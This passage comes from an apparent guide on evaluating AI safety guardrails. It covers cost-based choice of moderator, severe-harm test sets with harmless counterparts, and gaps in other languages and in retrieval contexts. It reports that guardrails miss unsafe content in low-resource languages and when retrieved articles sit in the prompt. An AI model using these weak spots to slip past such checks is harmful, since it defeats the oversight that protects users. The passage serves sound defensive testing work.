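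Choosing a moderator by expected cost doesn't automatically correct this. Hu calculated which moderator had the lowest expected cost for various shares of harmful content and various penalties for missing it. When 5% or less of the content was harmful, OLMo-2-7B had the lowest, even though it misses 54% of harmful items, although a larger penalty for misses favoured models that miss less. If 1% of content were harmful, a miss would have to be about 19 times as bad as a false alarm before Qwen2.5-32B, which misses 9%, had a lower expected cost than OLMo-2-7B (own calculation). A single penalty for misses also can't suit both instructions for making a weapon and mild insults.

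Severe harms therefore need their own set of cases and their own pass mark, separate from the average score. Specialists should write these cases in many wordings, without seeing how the candidates respond. A guardrail that fails this test should be rejected even if it agrees best with the main reference set. A guardrail that catches all of 300 severe cases probably misses fewer than 1% of similar cases. Each severe case also needs a harmless counterpart, such as a student's question about why a gas is poisonous, because a guardrail could otherwise pass by blocking the whole subject. Specialists can write cases only for harms they have thought of, so the developer should add new cases as incidents occur.

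### Other languages and contexts

Scores in English may not carry over to other languages. In *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026), ShieldGemma-27B classified 6% of misinformation prompts as unsafe in English, 2% in Nepali and none in Igbo. The classifier let nearly all the prompts through in all three languages, so the developer should look at the rates as well as the gaps between them.

The language of the policy can also affect the verdict. *From Evaluation to Guardrails* (2026), a Mozilla.ai report on 120 pairs of scenarios about refugees and asylum in five languages, found that guardrails gave different scores when the same policies were written in English and in Farsi. Guardrails that could read only the text also approved claims they could not check, such as the claim that an aid organisation exists. When the guardrails had tools such as web search, 90% of the verdicts stayed the same, but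 in one case the search revealed a factual error that the guardrail had previously missed.

Harmless text around a message can also change a guardrail's judgement. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) examines systems that retrieve documents and add them to the prompt. Ordinary Wikipedia articles made guardrails more likely to judge a query safe, which reduced false alarms but also caused them to miss some unsafe queries. A developer whose product retrieves documents should test guardrails with those documents in the prompt.

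For a multilingual system, the developer can extend paired testing by having native speakers translate each case and then comparing the outputs. The translators or local experts also need to check the labels, because the right answer may depend on the country. For example, someone claiming asylum could miss the deadline if the system gives them the one for another country.
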